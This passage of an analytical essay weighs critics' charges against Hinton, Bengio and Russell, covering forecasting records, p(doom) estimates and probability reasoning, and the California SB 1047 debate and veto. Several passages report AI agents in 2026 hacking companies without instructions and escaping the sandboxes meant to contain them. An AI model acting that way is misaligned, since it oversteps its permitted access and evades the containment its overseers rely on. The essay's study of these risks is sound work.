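Huang's "all" is therefore false, and the second item on the list alone refutes it. A narrower charge would have been harder to answer. Hinton has often been right about what neural networks would be able to do, but he was badly wrong in the one prominent case where he predicted how an institution would respond. He may have repeated the error in June 2026, when he told Big Technology that AI would replace everyone in call centres because demand there is "not so elastic". His interviewer replied that people who build AI for customer service say the software takes the simple calls and leaves staff more time for the rest, which is close to what happened in radiology.

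### LeCun's record

LeCun's forecasts should be judged the same way. He too backed neural networks early, and he made a notably successful forecast in December 2016, the same year as Hinton's radiology forecast. In a lecture, he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without human labels is most of the cake and the other methods are the icing and a cherry. Language models learn mainly without human labels, by predicting the next word of ordinary text.

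His predictions about what those models could not do were less accurate. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer questions of that kind by the end of that year.

In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical reason why language models were "doomed". Suppose that each word-sized step has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course. The probability that an answer of *n* steps stays correct is then

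(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. With an error rate of 1% per step, it gives a 1,000-step answer about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being correct. But newer models often notice and correct their mistakes, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had to get through far more than a thousand steps.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use language models as the central component of an AI system. His deadline is January 2030, and nearly two years after the prediction the leading systems are still built around language models.

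In his clearest misses, he underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. That is a reason to discount his statements about what AI cannot do, including those he uses to reassure people. It does not refute his separate argument that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

### From jobs to catastrophe

Forecasts about radiologists and about catastrophe both depend on a claim about how capable AI will become and when. Beyond that, radiologists' jobs depend on the price of scans, insurance contracts and payment rules, while human control of AI depends on what goals the systems acquire, how well anyone can supervise them and how governments respond. An error about the first set of factors is weak evidence of an error about the second, except that it may show that the forecaster neglects how institutions behave.

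Regulators, insurers and doctors all slowed AI's entry into radiology, and a critic could cite that exception to argue that society will perhaps slow dangerous AI in the same way. But radiology software needs federal clearance before anyone can sell it, and a doctor must usually sign off on the result. Hinton wants a similar system for advanced AI, which does not yet have one. An AI agent also doesn't need an insurer's approval to break into another company's computers.

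Gans cautiously concludes that if radiologists are thriving, even though their main task seemed so suited to AI, other workers have reason for some confidence about their jobs. One reader of Mousa's article doubted this because other workers, such as software developers, have no comparable legal protection.

Hinton's confidence is a more serious problem for him than the subject of his prediction. Suppose that events a well-calibrated forecaster calls "completely obvious" fail to happen 5% of the time, and that for an overconfident forecaster the figure is 40%. One failure is then eight times as likely from the overconfident forecaster, so a listener who had thought the two kinds of forecaster equally likely should now be 89% sure that this one is overconfident. Hinton's remark that it "might be 10 years" reduces the problem somewhat, but he still told people to act at once.

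An overconfident person puts probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, so correcting Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate for overconfidence could raise it as easily as lower it. To argue that the estimate is too high, a critic would need to show that Hinton consistently expects too much of AI too soon. He did with radiology, but in 2015 he expected human-level AI much later than he does now, and in 2017 he doubted the method behind the systems that later changed his mind.

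He has also become more careful, at least about catastrophe. Scribner notes that in August 2026 he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". No forecaster's track record could settle whether such a guess can be scientific, because nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

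## The charge of inconsistent probabilities and the estimates themselves

Hinton's 10% to 20% is probably the best-known p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. But since 2023 he has also answered similar questions with 10%, 20%, 50% and more than 50%, and he has called all such numbers guesses. A critic could fairly ask which of these answers he believes. Huang objects to all of them because he thinks such estimates have no scientific basis, whoever makes them.

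### The figures on record

Hinton at first declined to give a number. When CBS asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he put the chance between "naught percent and 100 percent" and added only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

He was more forthcoming in 2024. In May he told the BBC there was an even chance that people would have to deal with an AI trying to take over. In June he told METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but did not say so because other people thought it was lower. He found 10% to 20% plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew. He gave that range again on BBC radio in December.

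*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes only the first half of the METR remark. It accurately introduces the figure as Hinton's personal estimate but does not mention that he recommends a lower one.

Hinton had already used the phrase "wild guess" in the spring of 2025, when he gave CBS his usual range, as Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports. So he was not backing down when he repeated it in August 2026, in the interview that made it famous (CNN, 2026). A month later, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about former Anthropic researcher Coxon's claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton said 10% was reasonable and 1% was silly, though nobody knew how to make the estimate, according to *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026)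 on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

In July 2023, Bengio told ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20%. Fortune reports that in the autumn of 2025 he expected major risks within five to ten years and argued that even a 1% chance of an event as bad as extinction would be unacceptable.

| Date | Speaker | Figure | Event | Time span | Source |
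|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hinton | Between 0% and 100% | AI wipes out humanity | None given | *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* |
| July 2023 | Bengio | About 20% | A catastrophe, including one that people cause with AI | None given | ABC |
| May 2024 | Hinton | 50% | AI tries to take over | 5 to 20 years away | BBC |
| June 2024 | Hinton | More than 50% alone; 10% to 20% after counting other opinions | "The existential threat" | None given | METR session |
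| December 2024 | Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years | BBC radio |
| Spring 2025 | Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI takes control from people | None given | Fortune |
| July 2025 | Hinton | 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years | Digital Watch |
| Autumn 2025 | Bengio | None; even 1% is too much | Extinction or a comparable disaster | Major risks in 5 to 10 years | Fortune |
| August 2026 | Hinton | "A wild guess" | AI wipes out humanity | None given | CNN |
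| September 2026 | Hinton | About 10% is reasonable | AI kills everyone | 10 years, in Coxon's claim | 凤凰网 |

### Different questions

Many of these figures differ because they estimate the chances of different events. An AI that tries to take over might fail. If extinction requires such an attempt, and the two figures cover the same period, then a 50% chance of an attempt and a 10% to 20% chance of extinction imply that an attempt would succeed 20% to 40% of the time. The June 2024 figure of "more than 50%" is harder to reconcile, because a successful takeover cannot be more likely than an attempted one. It is consistent with the May figure only if it covers a longer period, includes other dangers, or refers to the threat arising rather than being carried out.

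Christiano's p(doom) in April 2023 depended heavily on which event counted as doom. He estimated about a 20% chance of an AI takeover and about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

Some estimates are also conditional. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Hinton's 10% to 20% as the risk once someone has developed superintelligence. A person who accepts 15% on that condition and sees a 70% chance of superintelligence in the period would put the overall risk from it at 10.5% (0.15 × 0.70).

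Hinton's two answers at METR differ in whose opinions they include. Suppose his own estimate is 50%, and an equally competent colleague says 1%. The simple average is 25.5%. He could instead convert both estimates to odds, 1 to 1 and 1 to 99, and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

√(1 × 1/99) ≈ 0.10, a probability of about 9%.

Hinton has not said that he used either formula, and his 10% to 20% lies between the two results. The choice of formula matters even more when the colleague is an extreme sceptic such as LeCun, who has put the risk below 0.01%. The simple average of that figure and Hinton's 50% is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1%.

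One person can therefore truthfully report several figures, one for what he would think on his own and others for what he thinks after listening to colleagues. Someone relying on Hinton alone should use the adjusted figure. Someone collecting estimates from many experts should ask each for the unadjusted one, or the same opinions will count twice. If three experts privately think 50%, 1% and 1%, the average is about 17%. If the first has already moved to 17% out of respect for the other two, averaging the three figures gives about 6%.

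His reasons are not entirely clear from his explanation at METR, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He may have been modest about his own judgement, or he may not have wanted to sound extreme. Neither reading suggests that he exaggerates, since the number he usually gives the public is lower than the one he reached on his own.

The time span matters as well. A 15% risk over 30 years, the middle of his range in December 2024, is much less than 15% over the next ten. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting safely through ten years is the cube root of the chance of getting through thirty:

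1 − 0.85^(1/3) ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

By the same method, the 10% over ten years that he found reasonable in September 2026 comes to 19% over 20 years, almost the same as the 20% he gave in July 2025. But that 20% over 20 years comes to 28% over 30 years, well above the range he gave in December 2024.

A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption, though, because a superintelligence cannot take over before it exists. If most of the danger falls in the few years after superintelligence arrives, someone who starts to expect it sooner will estimate nearly the same total risk over a shorter period.

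### Changes of mind and reporting errors

Hinton has changed his mind most clearly about timing. He told *Newsnight* that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. His estimate of the risk has changed less. When BBC radio asked him in December 2024 whether he still put it at one in ten, he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." The programme's guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, remarked that the estimate was going up, and Hinton said, "If anything." *The Guardian* reported that he had shortened the odds, which made his vague answer sound like a firm revision.

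He also told CNN that he was "a little less scared" than a year or so earlier, because people might be able to build AI systems that care more about humans than about themselves. He said this in the same month that he discussed AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Someone set on causing alarm would have had little reason to volunteer then that he was less scared.

Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from journalists. In the CNN interview, the anchor quoted the 10% to 20% range as the chance that AI would "wipe out humanity", and Hinton replied that such figures were gut feelings. Six weeks later, Scribner linked to that interview and called the range Hinton's "recent estimate" of the chance of "societal collapse", which many people could survive. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* gives 10% to 20% in its account of a talk he gave in August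 2025, but the summary above it gives the single figure 20%.

凤凰网 may contain another such slip. It applies the 30 to 50 years to the catastrophe itself, whereas in 2023 Hinton gave that span for the arrival of machines smarter than people. Hinton may also have confused the two himself, because he is sometimes careless about which event he is estimating. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him to confirm a 20% risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" within 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton said, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Moments later he accepted the same 20% for an AI that kills everyone. Since some catastrophes leave survivors, the first probability should be higher than the second.

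The charge of inconsistency therefore has some merit. Hinton does not always keep track of which event he is estimating, and his figures for 20 and 30 years do not quite agree. But most of the gap between 10% and "more than 50%" exists because he was answering different questions.

### Whether such a number means anything

"Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang told Klein, as Scribner reports. He was right about that, and Hinton largely agrees. Hinton told CNN there was no good evidence to base such a probability on, because nobody has dealt with anything like this before.

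In everyday use, a probability often means a frequency. A bus company can work out how often its journeys end in a crash by dividing crashes by journeys, but nobody can count how many worlds survived building a superintelligence. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed another meaning of probability, as a person's degree of belief. On this view, someone who is 10% sure of something would pay up to 10p for a ticket worth £1 if it turns out to be true. Degrees of belief must still obey the rules of probability. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't would pay up to £1.20 for two tickets that together are certain to return £1.

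Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a person can judge whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Consistency does not make an estimate accurate, since Hinton's 15%, Huang's 0% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% each follow the rules of probability.

Researchers judge the accuracy of people's probabilities by checking their calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she rates at 10% will happen. This check requires many forecasts, and human extinction would be a single event. Survival would also reveal little about whose estimate was better. A person who put the risk of extinction at 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and a person who put it at 10% gave survival a 90% chance. If the period passes safely, a listener who had found the two equally credible should favour the first by only 52%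 to 48%.

A probability that can't be checked against outcomes is more useful when the speaker shows how he reached it. According to ABC, Bengio's 20% drew on several inputs, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so he must also have allowed some chance of avoiding catastrophe even then. A reader who thinks human-level AI within the decade is nearly certain can raise the first input to almost 100%, which roughly doubles Bengio's estimate to 40%. The inputs are still opinions, but people can debate each one separately and test some of them. Readers have much less to examine in Hinton's estimate, which he based on gut feeling.

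A number from a Nobel laureate also sounds like the result of a calculation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside AI labs a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a level of risk it would never tolerate from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Critics are right that such an estimate carries false precision and borrowed authority, because Hinton's research gives him no way to tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

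His hedges are also hard to reconcile with some of his firmer remarks. If nobody knows how to make the estimate, it is unclear how he can call 1% silly, since ignorance is a reason to consider a wide range of values, which could include 1%. In the spring of 2025 he told CBS that the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, adding that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that". LeCun's estimate is below that range, Yampolskiy's is above it, and the median answers in Grace's surveys are within it.

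Refusing to use numbers also causes problems, because people can take the same words to mean very different odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who helped run their office, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the words. Hinton's "not inconceivable" is even vaguer. It could describe a risk of one in a million, which would justify little more than continued study, or one in five, which would justify much more.

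The term p(doom) reintroduces much of this vagueness, because people who use it often name no event, date or condition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. For similar reasons, Isaac King argued on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that people should stop using the term. Some critics think people use it mainly to signal that they take the risk seriously. A crude figure can still distinguish someone who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible from someone who thinks it is almost certain, and the two will want very different laws, but it is too imprecise to support a dispute over whether Hinton's estimate has risen from 10% to 15%.

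### The bus

Hinton defends his figure by arguing that a risk can be well below 50% and still be far too high. His example, which Constantin quotes from *The Guardian*, is that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from a 10% estimate that AI will probably be fine. It also makes the exact number less important, since few people would board at 1% either. Bengio makes the same point in his remark about a 1% risk of extinction.

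However, the analogy assumes what is in dispute. Its passengers accept the probability they have been told, perhaps from the company's crash records, whereas Huang denies that anyone has grounds for the 10%. Staying off a bus is also usually a minor inconvenience, because another will come. Giving up advanced AI could mean giving up new medicines, which is partly why Hinton does not ask for a halt. His proposal that regulators approve AI products before release is more like inspecting the bus's brakes than refusing to board.

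The comparison understates his case in two other ways. A passenger can refuse to board a bus, but a person who never uses AI would still die if a superintelligence killed everyone. After a bus crash, investigators can find the fault and make the next bus safer, but Hinton told *The Guardian* that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

### What 0% would require

Huang's own figure concerns a narrower event. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0%, while Hinton has usually spoken of decades. At a constant yearly rate, 15% over 30 years would mean a risk of about 2% between September 2026 and the end of 2030, and 10% over ten years would mean about 4%. The two men may therefore differ by only a few percentage points on the risk by 2030.

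A probability of zero is a much stronger claim than 2%. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could raise it, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone who held that probability could watch an AI seize a country's power grid and remain just as sure that nothing worse would follow. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of zero to anything logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

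If Huang meant literally zero, he would have to show that no AI system could acquire the necessary abilities by 2030, or that people would certainly stop any system that did. If he meant only that the risk is negligible, say below one in 10,000, he would have less to prove but would still need an argument. He knows more than almost anyone about how many chips the industry can make by then, and he could try to show that this is too few for such a system. A lack of data would not support his claim, because it undermines a confident estimate of 0% at least as much as a tentative estimate of 10%.

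LeCun has a milder version of the same problem. Axios reports that he regards any p(doom) as a wild guess, but also considers catastrophe from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Ranking two risks is a way of estimating them. To avoid guessing altogether, a sceptic would have to decline to give a number, as Hinton did in March 2023, and also give up the claim that the number is small.

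## The charge of policy naivety, and the fight over California's SB 1047

Accepting Hinton's 10% estimate doesn't settle what governments should do, and some critics call the scientists naive on that question. The charge deserves attention because someone who is right about a danger can still propose the wrong remedy.

The best version of the charge builds on the economist Joshua Gans's distinction between Hinton's prediction about reading scans, which was within his field, and his advice to stop training radiologists, which was outside it. Gans complains that scientists often take what they know and "extrapolate those into calls for action that they don't fully understand", and he thinks the AI debate has been full of this. In their book *Prediction Machines*, he and his co-authors had examined what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep for some time, such as choosing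 the image and overruling the machine when it lacks some piece of information. They found Hinton's prediction persuasive but doubted his advice, and their judgement about the advice was better than his even though they knew far less about neural networks.

A law on AI safety raises the same difficulty. Computer scientists can say whether a model might help someone attack a power grid, but they have no special knowledge of whether a duty to test the model would drive start-ups out of California, or how a court would read the word "reasonable". Hinton, Bengio and Russell had to take a position on such matters when they backed California's bill SB 1047 in 2024.

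### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to regulate developers of the largest AI models, which cost more than $100 million to train. According to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, developers would have to test whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or the making of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and put safeguards in place against it. They would also have to be able to shut down models still under their control. The bill also protected employees who reported safety problems and planned a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers.

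The bill backed these duties with a form of liability, as Gluck (2024) explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Wiener's assurance that the state's attorney general could sue only if a developer had failed to test a model or reduce the risk and a catastrophe had then occurred. The version of the bill then before the legislature, which Goldman describes, required annual audits and a certificate of compliance signed "under penalty of perjury". Legislators removed the perjury clause in August. The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly 49 to 15 in August.

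### What the scientists wrote

On 7 August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, sent California's leaders a letter, which they shared first with TIME (Pillay and Booth, 2024). In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it created no licences, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable (liable even if they had taken proper care) for a catastrophe. They wrote that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops.

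In part of the letter, the signatories made predictions within their own field. They wrote that catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", and that AI agents able to act without human direction would add to the danger. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 support the second point, although they caused no catastrophe. The signatories were too hasty in predicting that the mistake of weakening the bill would become more evident "within a year", because the break-ins came almost two years later.

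The letter's arguments about business are weaker. The four signatories dismissed as false the claim that the bill would drive start-ups away. They had a sensible reason, since few start-ups can spend $100 million on training a model, and the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. But none of them is an economist, and the bill could have indirectly affected start-ups that build on large companies' models. They also argued that if the risks are science fiction, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable" for them. That is a poor argument, because a company has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if nothing goes wrong.

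Hinton's separate statement for Wiener's office was much more general and didn't discuss any provision. He said the bill took "a very sensible approach" and that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". In September he joined more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies in a letter to the governor. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them as saying that it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. Their view helps to answer the charge of naivety, because some of them would have had to carry out the tests.

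### What the opponents said

Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, published the most detailed criticism by a scientist. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), she objected that developers cannot foresee every use of a model and should not be liable for other people's misuse. She expected the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", to devastate open-source development, since nobody wants to build on a program that its maker might turn off. She expected university research to suffer too, because it depends on open models. She also thought the $100 million threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

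These objections all concern the bill's text, and supporters answered them by citing it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that the bill did not require developers to predict every use, but covered only specific severe harms and asked for "reasonable safeguards" against them. Bengio answered Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange. Bengio (2024) pointed out that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their control, an exception written for open-source developers. Li's argument about the kill switch overlooks this exception. Wiener told Goldman that other bills dealt with bias and deepfakes and that "you can't do everything in one bill".

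Li's point about liability is stronger. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a concession to open-source developers. Anyone who spent more than that on modifying a model would become responsible for it, but the original developer would remain responsible for cheaper modifications, including those by strangers it could neither foresee nor stop. That is a good reason to hesitate before publishing a model. Bengio conceded that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought the caution was justified because a developer cannot recall a model once it is public, and people were already using one open model to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

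Ng also criticised the bill, writing in *Time* that its "fundamental mistake" was to regulate a general-purpose technology instead of its uses, VentureBeat reports. Two less famous critics were more specific. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, told Goldman that the standards were "frustratingly vague" and that officials could later move the thresholds. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face supported the aim of making developers accountable, but said the drafters had misunderstood who trains large models, since public bodies and coalitions of researchers do so as well as companies. Like Gans, Jernite identified something about institutions that the drafters had missed.

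Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, came closest to calling the bill's supporters naive. In an open letter she said that many in Congress thought SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reports. The phrase described the bill, but it implied that the people behind it were ill informed too. She repeated it on the radio and said California had a responsibility "to do the right thing". She also faced a question about her motives, because Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, though such a motive would not have made her criticism wrong. Pelosi said the reporters did not know what they were talking about, according to KQED.

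Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticised the bill in more detail. In a letter to Wiener, she said that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to because her committee had long experience with AI (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote again after the August amendments, acknowledging that they had made the bill clearer and more flexible but maintaining that "substantial problems" remained with its basic design. Her acknowledgement of the improvements suggests that she was not merely trying to discredit the bill's supporters.

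The day after Hinton endorsed the employees' letter, LeCun wrote that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he blamed on their "inexperience, naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and their "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". VentureBeat presented this as a reply to Hinton, but LeCun was more likely thinking of the companies' staff, since Hinton had been building neural networks for about half a century and no longer had an employer. LeCun was also calling them naive about technology, which is a different charge from Gans's. The employees' letter had warned that powerful models might soon help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. On this point the employees were better forecasters than LeCun, since less than two years later AI agents were hacking companies without instructions.

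Some opponents used cruder language. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* quotes a complaint that such regulation rests on an "illusion" promoted by "a handful of delusional think tanks", a charge that gives legislators nothing to check or amend.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to large systems even for "the most basic functions", without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

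Both reasons concern the bill's text and resemble what Li and Ng had said. The first has some force, because training gets cheaper, and a spending threshold that identifies the most capable models one year may miss equally capable ones a few years later. Later events have weakened the second. The AI agents behind the break-ins of 2026 escaped from environments meant to contain them, so a law that covered only models deployed in high-risk settings could easily have missed them. Whether danger depends on a model's abilities or on its use is also partly a technical question, which Hinton and Bengio are well qualified to judge.

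Newsom's message faintly echoes the charge of naivety. He called the bill "well-intentioned", said that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and complained that this one was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But he did not question any supporter's competence. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he told "those who say there's no problem here to solve" that he disagreed with them, so he probably did not think Hinton and Bengio were ignorant about the danger.

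Newsom may have had reasons for vetoing the bill beyond those he stated. Fortune (2024) reports that the technology industry had campaigned to defeat it, and that Newsom turned to a group of researchers led by Li to work out new safeguards for future legislation. Li is a computer scientist, so he evidently did not believe that computer scientists should stay out of policy. She also had a commercial interest, since her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

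Her appointment shows how selectively people apply the charge. Li, Ng and LeCun are senior scientists too, and they also had to make predictions outside their field to oppose the bill. Li wrote that it would "deal a death knell to academic AI", although she conceded that university models fell below the threshold. Her speciality, computer vision, does not help her make that forecast, which depends on research budgets and how university lawyers read statutes. If Gans's distinction counts against the professors who expected the bill to do little economic harm, it counts equally against those who expected it to do a great deal, and the veto meant that neither prediction was tested.

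The same mistake is possible in the other direction. Mark Lemley, a technology law expert at Stanford, said that the risk of rogue AI was "significantly overstated" and that people who worried about it were mostly mistaking a chatbot's ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence. Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* introduces him as a guide to the bill's pros and cons. Lemley is well qualified to say how courts would apply the bill, but a legislator has more reason to listen to Hinton, or to LeCun, about what AI systems can do.

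### China and enforcement

Opponents in 2024 also said that SB 1047 could let China take the lead in AI. By 2026 some critics were asking whether American rules could work at all. In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, reposted clips on X attacking Bill Gates, who had said AI was powerful enough to cause a billion deaths and had asked Congress for binding laws. Terzo (2026), in *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*, reports that one clip included the question of how Gates would stop Chinese models from developing the same abilities. Gates is not an AI scientist, but a critic could ask the same question of Hinton, who wants regulators to approve AI products before release.

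A safety rule that only American companies follow can still be useful, depending on what it requires. If an American model escapes through a flaw in its sandbox, the damage is the same whatever Chinese laboratories are doing, so a rule requiring better sandboxes has some value. A rule that delays American releases by a year is harder to defend, because a Chinese company could use the year to catch up and might take less care. Hinton and Bengio therefore ask for an international body as well as national laws.

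Critics have most reason to call that proposal naive. Bengio compares the guardrails he wants to nuclear arms controls, but a trained AI model is harder for inspectors to track than a missile because it is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes. The data centres used to train the largest models are easier to find, so inspectors could start there. Winning a Turing Award does not qualify Bengio to predict whether Beijing or Washington would let them in, but Sacks and other sceptics have no special knowledge of what China would accept either.

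### Hinton's insult to Trump

On 13 October 2026, the day Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for that international body, *The Guardian* published an interview in which he called President Trump "a corrupt, senile felon". Trump had recently said that the United States would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI, and had called people who said "AI" the enemy, though the White House still used the term, as Scribner (2026) reported for Axios.

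Besides insulting Trump, Hinton answered his suggestion that the AI industry could regulate itself. He said that oil and asbestos companies would have liked that too, and asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on cigarette packets, "in a six-point font, in dark grey on black". He also objected that superintelligence already had a clear meaning, and that calling a machine smarter than people doesn't make it so. Boniello (2026) quotes these arguments in the article, but the headline, *'Godfather of AI' Shreds Trump in New Interview as 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, includes only the insult.

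The insult also appears in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* (2026), and AlterNet used part of it for Yemi's *Nobel scientist calls Trump 'senile felon' and spots a troubling flaw* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) instead led with Hinton's criticism of Trump's knowledge, and Constantin's headline led with Hinton's remark that people are creating "alien beings".

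The Stochastic Parrot's *Hinton's insult reached five mastheads. His argument reached fewer* (2026) compares five reports of the interview. All five included the insult, but no single part of Hinton's argument appeared in all of them. Three included the comparison to oil and asbestos, and two mentioned the scientists' letter. These counts are only a rough indication, because language models did the counting and five articles are a small sample. Reuters covered the letter that day without mentioning the insult, so some readers did learn about the letter separately.

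By the standard that applies to Hinton's critics, his remark was an abusive ad hominem. A New York jury did convict Trump of falsifying business records in 2024, but that has no bearing on whether AI companies can regulate themselves. "Senile" is a medical judgement that Hinton is not qualified to make, and an odd insult from a 78-year-old whose critics hint at his own age. The remark was also politically unwise, because Hinton wants a federal system for approving AI, which would be hard to create without the president's support. Only a month earlier, he had spoken at a briefing for senators, and Trump's party controlled the Senate.

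Hinton has also commented on other political subjects, some of which he knows more about than others. In June 2026 he told Callaway (2026, *Geoffrey Hinton*) that Trump was undermining American science by attacking leading universities and making it harder for foreign graduate students to come. Hinton ran a university laboratory for decades, so he knows something about where new ideas in his field come from. He has no comparable basis for what he told Alpañés a week after the *Guardian* interview, that a Trump victory in the midterm elections would end American democracy. That article's headline also quotes him putting the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 1%, which is far below his usual range and which he had called silly the month before.

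Hinton has also come to favor stricter regulation. In 2024 he and his co-authors recommended SB 1047 partly because it would not require companies to get a government agency's permission to release a model. Two years later he was asking for a system that would require it. Jeffries, who had worried that officials would tighten the rules once they were in place, could take this as confirmation. Hinton could reply that AI agents had not yet broken into companies in 2024.

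### Bengio's and Russell's policy work

The charge of naivety fits Bengio less well. He has chaired the International AI Safety Report since governments commissioned it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 100 experts contribute, including specialists in economics and public policy, and about 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. In this role he has long had to reconcile people who disagree about AI and explain the evidence to officials. But the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so chairing it does not prove that he can design a good law.

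His reply to Li is better evidence of that. He discussed the shutdown exception, the cost threshold and companies' existing voluntary commitments, and called for amendments to meet some of the industry's concerns. He also wrote that a democratic process should decide how much risk to accept from open models, which leaves that judgement to people other than scientists.

Russell has policy experience too. He spent years arguing for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in July 2023 he and Bengio testified at the same Senate hearing on regulating AI. All three men have also sought help from outside their field. Lessig signed the letter supporting SB 1047, and he joined them again in a letter supporting a later California bill, SB 813, as did the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and others who work on policy. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet".

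## How these attacks differ from the cult and ideology charges against effective altruists

Critics of Hinton, Bengio and Russell have mostly talked about the men themselves, including what they know, what they own and what they have got wrong. When effective altruists warn about AI, their critics instead attack the movement, calling it a cult, an ideology or a front for a few rich donors, and say that nobody should trust its warnings.

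### Effective altruism, FTX and the OpenAI board

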